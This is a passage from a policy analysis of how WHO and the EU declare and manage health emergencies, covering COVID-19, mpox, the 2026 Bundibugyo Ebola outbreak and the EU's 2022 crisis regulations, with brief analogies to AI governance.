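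At the World Health Assembly's request, WHO set up a panel of outsiders to review these events. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led it. TheJournal.ie (2021) reported that the panel, in its interim findings, could not see why the committee had not met before the third week of January. The panel's final report, *COVID-19* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, May 2021), concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by the first meeting on 22 January. WHO had warned that the virus might spread between people, but the panel thought WHO should have told governments to assume that it did until the evidence showed otherwise.

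The panel's harshest finding was that most governments did little after 30 January, although the committee had said that strong measures could still stop the virus. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Many governments took concerted action only after WHO began to call COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after the declaration. The regulations did not use the word "pandemic" at the time. The panel gave two reasons for the delay: governments had not grasped the threat or did not know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting.

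The panel wanted future declarations to rest on clear, published criteria and, for diseases such as respiratory infections, on precaution. It also wanted WHO to tell countries, on the day of a declaration, what to do and who should do it. The panel believed that its recommendations as a whole, which also covered money, inspections and vaccines, would have stopped the pandemic had they been in place. That is hard to believe, because most governments ignored the alarm in February 2020 and would probably have ignored one raised eight days earlier.

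### Mpox: overruling the committee, and a second alarm bell

Britain reported a case of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, in a traveller from Nigeria on 7 May 2022. Within weeks many countries were finding patients who had never been to Africa. On 23 June the committee advised against declaring an emergency, though a few members dissented. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one.

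Tedros declared a PHEIC anyway, on 23 July. He was the first Director-General to do so without the committee's support. He said he had acted as a tie-breaker, although members had split nine to six against a declaration and the decision was his regardless of their vote. By then WHO knew of more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, but only five deaths. Members who opposed the alarm pointed out that severe illness was rare and that almost all the patients were men who have sex with men, whom an alarm might stigmatise. Those in favour thought the outbreak plainly met the definition. New cases fell from August, as men at risk changed their behaviour and got vaccinated, but it is unclear how much the declaration contributed.

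In 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, declared an emergency over mpox a day before WHO did. Mpox had been spreading in Congo for months and had recently reached Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. Africa CDC's statute, which the Union's members amended in 2022, allows the agency's head to declare a public health emergency of continental security. Jean Kaseya, the Director-General, used this power for the first time on 13 August, after an advisory group of experts had unanimously recommended it. WHO's Emergency Committee met the next day and advised Tedros to declare a PHEIC, which he did at once.

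Tedros had announced on 7 August that he would call the committee, so Africa CDC did not force WHO to act, though its declaration may have made a refusal more awkward. The African declaration has a separate legal basis and allows Africa CDC to lead and coordinate the response on the continent. Neither alarm required rich countries to give up vaccine. Kaseya estimated that Africa needed ten million doses, when about 200,000 were available.

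When two bodies can each raise the alarm, one hesitant official cannot prevent it. But the two bodies can also contradict each other, as they did when WHO ended its mpox emergency on 5 September 2025 and Africa CDC kept its own in force.

### Why the alarms came late

Both the COVID-19 committee and the panel that reviewed the 2014 Ebola response blamed the all-or-nothing alarm. An intermediate level would have suited the Kivu outbreak, which was grave for the region but not for the world. Yet the swine flu alarm used a six-phase scale and was disputed as bitterly as any. The 2011 review found that scale needlessly complex, with more phases than distinct responses. More levels help only if each one triggers different actions. A milder alarm in January 2020 would have done little to move governments that ignored the strongest one.

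Good evidence also supports the fear of travel and trade bans. Several countries banned Mexican pork in 2009, although eating pork does not spread influenza. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal note that WHO has used its recommendations since 2007 to argue against travel and trade restrictions, and that governments often impose them anyway. However, holding off on a declaration gives little protection, since some airlines had stopped flying to the countries with Ebola before WHO declared an emergency in August 2014. This fear also cannot explain the delay over mpox in 2022, when hardly anyone proposed closing borders.

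Deference to the affected state fits West Africa best. It may also have played a part in January 2020, given how warmly the committee praised China, but the members had other grounds for doubt, and their minutes do not show which mattered most to them. The first mpox alarm is again the exception, because the outbreak was in dozens of countries, many of them rich, and WHO had no single government to appease. *The World Health Organization* (2021), a paper by the secretariat of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, concluded that the Director-General has most of the formal powers the job requires, but that pressure from member states, especially wealthy ones, makes them hard to use.

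Heath offers a broader explanation. He thinks that whether a situation justifies extraordinary power is a political question, but WHO puts it to scientists. This would explain why the Kivu committee weighed the benefits of an alarm, and why fifteen people with the same mpox data split nine to six. But it does not explain why the 2009 committee, made up of much the same kind of experts, acted so quickly.

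The difference in 2009 was that WHO and many governments had spent a decade planning for an influenza pandemic, so everyone involved knew what a new strain in two countries might mean. But the planners had mostly had H5N1 bird flu in mind, which killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, and WHO found it hard to change course when the new virus turned out to be much milder. An AI body that drew up scenarios in advance could react as quickly, but it would need an equally quick way to drop a scenario that did not fit.

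### Heath's three remedies

Heath proposed changes that WHO could mostly make without amending the regulations. Under his "managed decentralisation", national authorities would lead the response with help from networks of laboratories, regulators and charities, and WHO would step in once they could no longer cope. The Emergency Committee would start work much earlier, before anyone knew whether there was an emergency, and would gather evidence on how well national health systems were managing. WHO had already done something similar with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease. The committee on MERS first met in 2013 and had met nine times by June 2015 without finding an emergency.

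An early committee would have helped in the spring of 2014, because Médecins Sans Frontières could have taken its warnings to a group outside the regional office. Waiting until national authorities are overwhelmed is riskier. China had a large and capable health system in January 2020, and the virus had reached other countries before anyone could have shown that it was failing. Waiting would work even worse for published model weights, which no government can recall, however competent.

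Epistemic openness means choosing advisers whose expertise covers the consequences of their advice. If a decision will affect trade, civil liberties or development, Heath wants people who understand those subjects on the committee, alongside doctors and virologists. Appointments would be provisional at first so that the public could comment, and WHO would keep reviewing the membership as the crisis changed. He admits that a wider committee may give muddled advice, and that the specialists who understand the data best may dominate anyway. WHO took a small step in this direction in 2014, when it appointed a bioethicist to advise the Ebola committee.

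The Independent Panel instead wanted criteria so clear and objective that less would depend on who sat on the committee. Heath doubts that this is possible. He argues that experts will bend rigid rules to fit the facts, and swine flu is a good example. But loose rules are also dangerous, because they let the Kivu committee bring in a test that governments had never agreed to. The sleeping contracts tied a declaration to particular measures. Without such commitments, a precautionary alarm would be easy to raise and withdraw, and both problems would shrink.

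Heath proposes forced dissent to counter groupthink. During swine flu, the committee met only when Chan called it, usually to discuss a proposal from WHO's own staff. Her draft statement circulated during the meeting, and the members decided by consensus. Heath would have each expert write a short statement beforehand, saying what WHO should do, why, and perhaps what evidence would change their mind. WHO could publish the statements at once or later. He is more wary of opening the meetings to the public, because the real discussion might then move elsewhere.

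When Heath wrote this, the committee and the Director-General had always agreed in public. Members have since disagreed openly without any such rule, in 2020 and again in 2022, but this left the Director-General without clear advice. The Director-General declared no alarm when the committee split in January 2020, but did declare one when it split in July 2022. Governments designing a new procedure could decide beforehand what happens when a committee splits. For instance, a split could trigger a short alarm that lapses unless someone renews it.

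### Who holds the Director-General to account

Heath mainly examines how WHO reaches a decision. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, who criticise him for not showing clearly how WHO's powers lead to specific acts, ask what happens when a Director-General decides badly. Courts offer almost no remedy. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and only against other states. The Court can give an advisory opinion on an international organisation's duties, but it cannot enforce that opinion. Immunity has blocked the attempts to sue international organisations in national courts. The law is even less developed on failure to use an emergency power, which was the complaint in 2014.

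Political checks therefore matter more. A review committee can examine WHO's conduct and report to the World Health Assembly, though the Director-General appoints its members. The Council of Europe publicly questioned WHO officials about swine flu, and the UN ran its own inquiry after Ebola. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal regard damage to WHO's reputation as a real penalty, because WHO mostly gives advice and so depends on governments trusting it.

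Member states can also withhold money or leave. The United States moved to leave WHO in 2020 over its handling of COVID-19, reversed course under President Joe Biden, and left in January 2026. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal count such pressure as a form of accountability, but fault it because it gives rich countries far more influence than poor ones and because private donors answer to their own boards rather than to any public. If every unhappy government opened an inquiry, WHO might be unable to work.

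Criticism after one crisis can also distort the next decision. Some diplomats suspected that WHO hesitated over Ebola in 2014 because critics had accused it of exaggerating swine flu. The officials' motives are hard to prove, and budget cuts had also weakened WHO's emergency staff. But officials have a clear incentive to wait, because a false alarm quickly results in unused vaccine, whereas the harm from a late alarm becomes clear only after many people have died, and even then officials can blame the governments that failed to act.

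Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal complain that the Independent Panel wanted a stronger role for WHO in emergencies without a matching check on how it used its power. The panel also proposed limiting the Director-General to a single seven-year term, to make the office more independent. A Director-General who does not need votes for re-election can more easily offend a powerful government. But the proposal would remove one of the few chances member states have to punish a bad decision.

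## The Ebola alarm of May 2026, declared before the experts met

On Sunday 17 May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. A laboratory had identified the virus only two days earlier. It was the first PHEIC under the amended regulations, and the first that a Director-General had declared before convening an Emergency Committee. But the virus had already been spreading unnoticed for at least three weeks, and by early December it had killed more than 6,000 people.

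The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the epidemics in West Africa and Kivu. It had caused two known earlier outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and in Congo in 2012, and killed 30 to 50 per cent of patients. There was no approved vaccine or drug against it.

### A negative test in Bunia

The earliest known patient was a nurse in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province in north-eastern Congo, who fell ill on 24 April. The outbreak probably began earlier. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) cites an American estimate that the first case occurred around 1 April. The Red Cross thinks three of its workers, who later died, were exposed to the virus in late March.

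The laboratory in Bunia tested the first samples on 30 April, WUWF (2026) reported. It used GeneXpert, an automated machine that Congo relies on for most of its Ebola surveillance, and the results were negative. The machine's Ebola test detects only the species that caused most past outbreaks, as MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains, so it could not have found Bundibugyo virus. Local authorities concluded from the result that the illness was not Ebola, according to WZID's *Congo reports sharp rise in Ebola cases*. Having no test might have done less harm, because doctors would then have had to keep considering Ebola. Safety tests for AI models can mislead in the same way if they cover only known dangers.

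On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area of Ituri. Four health workers there had died within four days, according to *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a report by WHO's regional office for Africa. Investigators went to the area, but the samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the national laboratory in Kinshasa because the only other laboratory that could test for the virus was in Goma, which rebels controlled. Two Congolese officials told Reuters reporters Bonnerot, Kasongo and colleagues that staff had not stored or shipped the samples properly.

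The Kinshasa laboratory found Bundibugyo virus in eight of thirteen samples, and Congo declared an outbreak on 15 May. Uganda confirmed its first case the same day. The patient had travelled from Congo, entered a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died there three days later. On 16 May Uganda confirmed a second case in Kampala, in another traveller from Congo with no apparent link to the first.

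WHO (2026) describes a "critical four-week detection gap" between the first patient's symptoms and the laboratory result, although the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. It blames the gap mainly on health workers who did not suspect Ebola. That seems unfair to the staff in Bunia, who sent samples for testing within a week. Ebola's early symptoms also resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in the region.

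Some critics blame WHO instead, because it knew of the deaths on 5 May but waited for laboratory confirmation before telling the public. *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence* (2026) describes several warning signs already present in those ten days, including a surge of patients with similar symptoms, the deaths of health workers and heavy traffic across the Ugandan border.

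WHO had some reason to wait, because most such reports are false alarms. WHO (2026) reported that its staff found 76 possible signs of Ebola in 23 countries and territories between 18 May and 28 August, and that further checks ruled out 70 of them. A full PHEIC on 5 May would have been hard to justify. The early alert that states rejected during the 2024 negotiations would have suited this period better. WHO could have used it to tell hospitals in neighbouring countries to isolate feverish patients from Ituri before the first one reached Kampala.

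### Declaring first, consulting afterwards

WHO's statement announcing the PHEIC, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), cites the second paragraph of Article 12, on consulting the affected state. Tedros had spoken to the health ministers of Congo and Uganda. Three days later, he explained that he had acted first "in view of the need for urgent action" (WHO, 2026).

Article 12 leaves the order of events unclear. In *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal researcher Reza Khabook reads it as Tedros did, to mean that once the affected states agree, the committee advises only on recommendations. WHO's statement covered the other matters that the article tells a Director-General to consider, but not the committee's advice, which did not yet exist. A government that disliked a future declaration could object to this gap, so settling the point in the text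 would be safer.

In its statement, WHO addressed each part of the definition of a PHEIC in turn. It called the event extraordinary because officials had reported 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in at least three health zones, and because the high share of positive samples suggested a much larger outbreak. The two unconnected patients in Kampala also suggested this, and they proved that the disease had crossed a border. Finally, WHO argued that establishing the extent of the outbreak and controlling it required other countries' help.

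The statement originally included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, a city of many millions, but a second test came back negative and WHO corrected the text the same day. The mistake did not matter here because the case for an alarm was strong without it. It does show the risk a Director-General takes by acting on evidence that is a day old, though a committee might not have caught the mistake either.

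Tedros did not declare a pandemic emergency, which requires that a disease be spreading widely within several countries or be at high risk of doing so. On 17 May only two countries had confirmed cases, and both of Uganda's patients had come from Congo. WHO rated the global risk as low. Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill, so it is less likely than influenza to spread worldwide.

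Without a committee, Tedros could not yet issue temporary recommendations, so WHO instead published several pages of "WHO advice" with the declaration, to be refined once the experts had met. They met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Tedros issued the formal recommendations on 22 May, five days after the declaration.

Declaring the alarm before the committee met changed the committee's task. "Our prime aim was to support the decision", its chair, Lucille Blumberg of the University of Pretoria, told reporters (Anderson 2026, Health Policy Watch). The committee on the Kivu outbreak had advised against an alarm three times. Experts who meet two days after a declaration and disagree with it would have to ask the Director-General to withdraw it, a much larger step than advising him to wait. Declaring first makes another long delay less likely, but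 it also weakens one of the few checks on a Director-General who is wrong.

### Advice by level of risk

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) divides countries into three groups and gives each its own recommendations.

| Countries | Risk | Main recommendations | Reporting of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo and Uganda | Very high in Congo, high in Uganda | Follow every contact for 21 days, investigate alerts within 24 hours, screen departing travellers | Daily |
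| Countries that border them | High | Prepare laboratories and response teams, treat a single suspected case as an emergency | Immediately |
| All others | Low | Prepare to detect sick travellers, discourage travel to affected areas | Immediately |

A country that finds a case moves into the first group at once, without a new decision by WHO. Its government can therefore read in advance what WHO will expect of it. The Independent Panel asked for much the same after COVID-19.

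All three groups must also tell WHO about any measure that affects international traffic, and use a standard WHO form to report every three months on how they are carrying out the recommendations. These reports partly make up for the regulations' lack of a checking mechanism, but governments fill them in themselves.

WHO updated the recommendations twice. The August version added more detailed guidance for Congo and a section on mass gatherings and travel within the country, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee met on 18 August, and WHO issued the new text on 24 August. Unless WHO had extended the May version, its three months had run out two days earlier. The gap probably made no difference to anyone in Ituri. But if emergency measures were binding, a two-day gap could let a company or government resume whatever the measures had stopped.

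### Entry bans

On 17 May, WHO told countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures "have no basis in science" and push people towards unmonitored crossings. The milder recommendations of 22 May did not advise suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time", which left room to change the advice later.

By then the United States had already barred entry to nationals of Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, although South Sudan had reported no cases. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days and linked the measure to the football World Cup, which it was about to co-host. The United States also arranged to build a quarantine centre for Americans on a Kenyan military base, with no role for Kenya's health authorities, but the Kenyan High Court suspended the plan.

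Khabook argues that the blanket restrictions probably breach Article 43, which requires a scientific basis and the least restrictive measure that would work. Studies of earlier outbreaks found that travel restrictions delay the spread of a disease but do not prevent it, and that the effect soon wears off. A government might still find a delay useful during a large tournament, but a ban by nationality is a poor way to get one, because it keeps out a Ugandan who has not been near a patient for months and lets in an American who has just come from a hospital in Bunia. One of the first foreigners to catch the virus was an American surgeon working in Congo, whom doctors evacuated to Germany.

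The bans are what WHO officials feared in 2014 and the Kivu committee in 2019, but it is less clear that the PHEIC caused them. The outbreak was front-page news from 15 May, and the American government would probably have acted on the reports from Kampala anyway. In late August WHO was still advising against all travel restrictions.

### Money, supplies and vaccines

WHO could spend some money at once. Tedros released US$3.9 million from its contingency fund, and by 20 May nearly seven tonnes of supplies and a team of 35 experts had reached Bunia. The European Union gave €15 million and organised flights carrying 100 tonnes of supplies. Germany promised about €160 million for Congo and Uganda over two years, but this was general development aid.

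The United States, Britain, Germany and the Gates Foundation also made pledges soon after the declaration. Think Global Health reported that on 28 May Africa CDC, which had declared its own continental emergency, complained that total pledges had shrunk within a week from $500 million to $290 million. That is a little over half of the $518 million that Africa CDC and WHO sought for their joint plan (Langtree 2026, *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates*). A declaration gives donors a reason to pledge money but does not oblige them to pay it.

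The alarm also started the countdown for the 100 Days Mission, under which governments and drug companies aim to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within a hundred days of a PHEIC. *Day Zero* (2026), from the mission's secretariat, IPPS, counted from 17 May. A trial of treatments began enrolling patients on 2 July, day 46. On day 102, health workers began to receive Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the more common Ebola virus, although nobody knew whether it protected people against Bundibugyo virus. Experts did not recommend the first two vaccines designed for this virus for a trial until early November, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). Declaring the emergency two days earlier or later would hardly have changed this timetable, because no doses were ready for a trial in May.

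### Twelve thousand cases

The table shows the confirmed cases and deaths that WHO reported in Congo.

| Date | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 83 | 9 |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

Part of the early rise came from better testing, since there were already 746 suspected cases on 21 May. Even so, by the end of July this was the largest Ebola outbreak ever reported in Congo, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By September it was the second largest anywhere, after the West African epidemic, which had more than 28,600 cases.

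At its second meeting, in August, the committee found that the epidemic was growing fast enough to be "of grave concern" but still did not consider it a pandemic emergency. A few days later, the Independent Panel's statement *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) called for more money, better access to tests and treatments, and closer coordination. *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) found that the response was missing its targets for case alerts, contact tracing, testing, isolation and safe burials.

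After a third meeting on 17 November, Tedros kept the PHEIC in force. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported that the new recommendations call for faster trials, safer injections and less delay between the first symptoms and treatment. By then Kenya and Nigeria had also found cases, but neither country reported new cases between 6 and 17 November.

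The outbreak in Congo has slowed somewhat. WHO counted about 94 new confirmed cases a day in mid-August, some of them from a backlog, and about 62 a day in the second half of November. But WHO says health workers still see only 79 to 84 per cent of known contacts each week, against a target of 95 per cent. Of the 720 people who died in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 died outside treatment centres, where they could infect relatives and mourners. Fighting keeps response teams out of some areas, and many people are afraid of the teams or have fled their homes.

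Uganda did far better, with 20 confirmed cases and two deaths by the time its outbreak ended on 27 August. By 11 June, 14 of its 19 cases had come from abroad (*National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*, 2026), so the virus had little chance to spread locally. The government postponed the Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people, and by 18 May health workers were following 127 contacts of the first two patients.

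### Whether speed helped

Tedros declared the emergency two days after laboratory confirmation and twelve days after WHO's first alert. The same step took 138 days in West Africa and 350 in Kivu, counting from the first official report. Most of the improvement came from his willingness to act at once. Skipping the committee saved at most two days, because the experts met on 19 May and WHO might have been able to gather them sooner. In 2009 the Director-General declared the swine flu emergency on the same day the committee met.

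Much more time was lost to the wrong test in Bunia, and no procedure in Geneva could recover it. Fifteen days passed between the first negative result and the announcement of the outbreak, and the virus had probably been spreading for weeks before that. Think Global Health calculated that the outbreak, when officials announced it, was about five times as large as the one in West Africa had been at the same stage.

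US Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that WHO supports national surveillance and does not replace it. Many critics blamed Rubio's own government, which had cancelled about 80 per cent of the global health awards of USAID, its foreign aid agency. Khabook writes that thousands of community health workers who watched for outbreaks lost their jobs as a result. They might have reported the first deaths sooner. But Tedros declined to blame the cuts alone, and money alone would not have prevented the false result on 30 April, because the laboratory had a working machine that could not detect this virus.

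The effect of the fast declaration is harder to judge. It brought supplies and early pledges, and gave every government a list of things to do within hours. It may have contributed to Uganda's success, but Uganda found its first patient before the declaration and did not have to trace contacts during a war. In Congo, the epidemic grew for months despite the declaration. A slower declaration might have made things worse, but probably not by much, because the main obstacles were fighting, mistrust, the late start and the lack of a vaccine.

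## The European Union's health crisis rules before and after COVID-19

WHO can raise an alarm, but it cannot give orders and has little money. The European Union can pass binding laws and has a large budget, so a European emergency procedure could in principle go much further. But the EU's 27 member states run their own health systems, and its treaties mostly limit it to supporting and coordinating them. When COVID-19 reached Europe in early 2020, national governments closed borders and stopped mask exports before agreeing on a common response. In 2022 the EU created two emergency powers, one to recognise a European health emergency and one to secure medical supplies, but it appears to have used neither so far.

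### Seven weeks of meetings

In 2020 the EU had four arrangements for spotting a health crisis and responding to it together.

- The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an agency near Stockholm, tracks infectious diseases and assesses the risk they pose. The EU founded it after SARS. It can advise governments but not instruct them.
- The Early Warning and Response System (EWRS) is a closed computer network. National health authorities, ECDC and the European Commission, the EU's executive, use it to send one another alerts.
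- The Health Security Committee consists of officials from national health authorities, with the Commission in the chair. They compare what each country is doing and try to agree on common advice.
- The Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) belongs to the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency can use it to open a shared web page, order joint situation reports or call crisis meetings.

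All four were at work before WHO declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020. But national governments took the decisions that mattered most in early March.

| Date in 2020 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Commission | Opened an alert in the EWRS |
| 17 January | Health Security Committee | Held its first meeting on the virus |
| 28 January | Croatia, as Council presidency | Activated IPCR to share information |
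| 2 March | Croatia, as Council presidency | Moved IPCR to its highest level |
| 3 March | France | Requisitioned stocks of masks |
| 4 March | Germany | Banned exports of protective equipment |
| 11 March | Austria | Began checks at the Italian border |
| 14 March | Denmark | Closed its borders to most foreigners |
| 15 March | Commission | Required licences to export protective equipment from the EU |
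| 16 March | Germany | Began checks at most of its western and southern borders |
| 16 March | Commission | Published guidelines on border measures |
| 17 March | National leaders | Agreed to restrict travel into the EU |

The Health Security Committee had first met almost seven weeks before Germany stopped exports, so a late start does not explain the failure. ECDC's advice partly explains it. On 14 February ECDC still rated the risk to people in the EU as low, and a week later doctors found a large outbreak in northern Italy. By the time ECDC raised its rating on 2 March, many governments were looking for masks at once. Italy had asked for masks in late February through the EU's civil protection mechanism, a scheme for sharing help in disasters, but no other member had offered any.

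The EU treaties forbid members to restrict exports to one another but allow exceptions to protect health. Germany lifted its export ban on 19 March, after the Commission had put controls on exports leaving the EU. Those controls let governments keep masks in Europe without blocking shipments to Italy. The border checks lasted much longer, and the Commission issued its guidelines only after several countries had introduced the checks.

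The Health Security Committee could not have prevented any of this because it could only advise, and its members came from health ministries, while other ministries usually decided on trade and borders. An AI coordinating body made up of technology officials would have the same weakness if defence or trade ministries made the relevant national decisions.

### Alerts under the 2022 regulation

The main new law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2371* (2022), in force since 26 December 2022. It covers infectious diseases as well as chemical, environmental and unknown threats to health. Its legal basis is Article 168 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which leaves health policy and health care to the member states. All opinions, guidance and recommendations under the regulation are therefore non-binding.

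A national authority must enter an alert in the EWRS when a threat meets three conditions. First, the threat must be unexpected, potentially deadly on a large scale, fast-growing, or too much for the country to handle. Second, it must affect more than one member state, or be able to. Third, it must call for a coordinated European response, or be likely to. The Commission can also enter an alert, so if it knows about a threat that a government has not reported, it can still warn the other member states.

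The regulation sets few deadlines in hours. A government that notifies WHO of a possible international emergency must issue an alert in the EWRS at the same time, so WHO's limit of 24 hours after the national assessment also applies to that alert. For threats that concern only Europe, the regulation sets no limit in hours. It requires authorities to "promptly" send the information they have and leaves the detailed procedure to the Commission.

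The alert should include whatever the authorities know that may help others respond, such as the type and origin of the agent, how it spreads, how laboratories can detect it and which supplies are short. Governments need not wait until they have all this information, but they must update the alert as they learn more. They may withhold information if they believe disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. This exception rarely matters for a measles outbreak, but governments could use a similar one to withhold most of what they know about a dangerous AI model.

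The EWRS also has a separate channel for personal data, which health authorities need to trace a patient's contacts. Only the countries involved in the tracing receive these messages, and the system deletes them within 14 days. The other countries still see the alert. An AI alarm system could divide its messages in the same way, sending a general warning to every government and the dangerous technical details only to those who need them to fix the problem.

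After an alert, the Commission can have an EU agency assess the risk. The regulation specifies in advance which agency does this, so officials do not have to argue about it while the threat grows. For example, ECDC assesses infectious diseases and threats of unknown origin, the chemicals agency assesses chemical threats, and the food safety authority assesses contaminated food. National authorities receive the assessment 24 hours before the public does, unless the threat is too urgent to wait.

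The Health Security Committee still coordinates the response. It adopts its advice by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority (18 of the 27 countries), so one government can no longer hold up the advice. Outvoted members may attach their reasons for disagreeing, and governments can still ignore the advice.

The regulation does little to address the events of March 2020. Before a government adopts or ends a health measure, it must consult the other governments, especially its neighbours. If the matter is too urgent for that, the government may act first and inform them promptly afterwards. In March 2020 almost every government would have called its measures urgent. Changes to the EU's border rules in 2024 allow the Council to impose common restrictions on travel into the EU during a large health emergency, but each country still decides on checks at its borders with other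 members.

### Recognising an emergency without WHO

Article 23 of Regulation 2022/2371 lets the Commission recognise a "public health emergency at Union level". The earlier 2013 law had allowed something similar, but mainly to speed up the approval of medicines and only while WHO had not yet declared an emergency. Under the new rules, the Commission must tell WHO what it intends to do and share its analysis, but it need not wait for WHO to agree or to declare a PHEIC.

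The test is whether the threat "endangers public health at Union level", which the regulation does not define further. Before deciding, the Commission must consider any opinion from ECDC, another EU agency or a new Advisory Committee on public health emergencies. The Commission chooses the committee's independent experts to suit the threat, and a Commission official chairs the meetings. Together, the members must cover social, economic and behavioural questions as well as medicine, much as Heath had recommended for WHO. The Commission must publish their names and qualifications, and the minutes are also public.

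The Commission also normally needs the backing of a committee of national officials, which is formally separate from the Health Security Committee. A proposal passes if at least 15 countries that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population support it. If there is no such majority either for or against, the Commission cannot go ahead.

In urgent cases the Commission recognises the emergency at once and only then puts its decision to the officials, within 14 days. It must withdraw the decision if a majority of the same size votes against it. Otherwise the decision can stand for up to six months under the EU's general rules for urgent acts.

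Suppose ten countries with 40 per cent of the population oppose recognising an emergency and the other seventeen support it. Under the normal procedure, the supporters have too small a share of the population, so the emergency is not recognised. Under the urgent procedure, the opponents have too few votes to cancel the recognition, so it stands. WHO has no such rule for a divided Emergency Committee. The European procedure decides in advance what happens when countries are divided, and it favours action when time is short. It also gives the Commission a reason to call a case urgent whenever it expects a close vote.

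A recognition does not oblige anyone to close schools or wear masks. It makes further measures possible, including:

- special rules for monitoring and preventing shortages of medicines and medical devices
- faster ways to develop, buy and distribute medical supplies
- the dispatch of the EU Health Task Force, a pool of outbreak experts that ECDC runs
- the activation of IPCR.

Recognition has no fixed end date under the normal procedure. The Commission must end it as soon as the threat no longer meets the test, so when it ends depends largely on the Commission's judgement.

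This power probably would not have helped in January 2020, because ECDC was less worried than WHO when WHO declared its emergency. If the Commission had followed ECDC's advice, it would probably have recognised an emergency only at the end of February, when Italy was already struggling. The right to act without WHO is valuable when WHO hesitates, as it did over Ebola in 2014, but only if the EU's own experts see the danger sooner.

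### The emergency framework for medical supplies

The second law, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2372* (2022), covers what it calls medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, medicines, tests and protective equipment. It has no effect until the Commission recognises a European emergency and the Council then activates the emergency framework. The Council may do this on a proposal from the Commission, and it chooses which of the framework's measures to apply.

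Some of these measures let the Commission collect information. It can draw up a list of critical supplies and monitor supply and demand. It can also ask manufacturers for their production capacity and stocks, and they have five days to reply. In early 2020 nobody had such an overview for the whole of Europe. But the regulation contains no fines for companies that refuse.

Other measures let the Commission buy supplies on behalf of the countries that want it to, help factories expand or switch products, start emergency research plans and draw on emergency funds. The main precedent for joint buying was the purchase of COVID-19 vaccines. If a company abandons a product that the Commission has paid for, or cannot deliver it on time, the Commission can require the company to license its patents and know-how on fair terms.

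The framework lasts for at most six months. At least three weeks before it expires, the Commission must report to the Council on whether it is still needed. The Council may then extend it repeatedly, by up to six months each time. The measures also end automatically if the Commission ends its recognition of the emergency, so either institution can stop the framework.

Activating any of the measures creates a Health Crisis Board, with one representative from each member state and one from the Commission. The Commission and the Council presidency chair it together. The board advises on what to buy and how, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The Commission must consult the board before acting whenever it can, and must give the board its reasons if it rejects an opinion. This gives governments a say in each purchase without letting any one of them block it.

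The board exists only while the framework is active. In a new crisis, governments would have to name their representatives and the board would have to adopt its rules of procedure while every country is trying to buy the same goods. The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a Commission department set up in September 2021, is supposed to shorten this delay by drafting the board's rules and purchasing mandates in advance. A standing board that met twice a year would shorten it more reliably, and its members would already know one another.

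### Why the Council could act alone

The European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2022/2371 together, as they do with most EU laws. The Council adopted Regulation 2022/2372 by itself under Article 122(1) of the treaty, which lets it take measures "appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the Commission, especially if there are severe problems with the supply of certain products. Parliament has no vote under this article, so EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0294/NLE* lists the regulation as non-legislative.

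The choice of article explains why the regulation, which covers vaccines and masks, is worded as an instrument of economic policy, meant to prevent unemployment, market disruption and damage to the EU's internal market. The Council may activate the framework only as far as the economic situation warrants, while taking into account the need to protect health. Article 168 gives the EU only limited powers over health, so the drafters based the law on the economic harm that a shortage would cause.

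### Mpox, hantavirus and Ebola

The first mpox emergency, in July 2022, came before either law was in force. The second began in August 2024. That month, HERA announced that it would buy about 175,000 vaccine doses and donate them to African countries, which it could do with ordinary funds. The emergency framework had still never been activated by the time of the European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations of the Health Emergency Preparedness* (2025).

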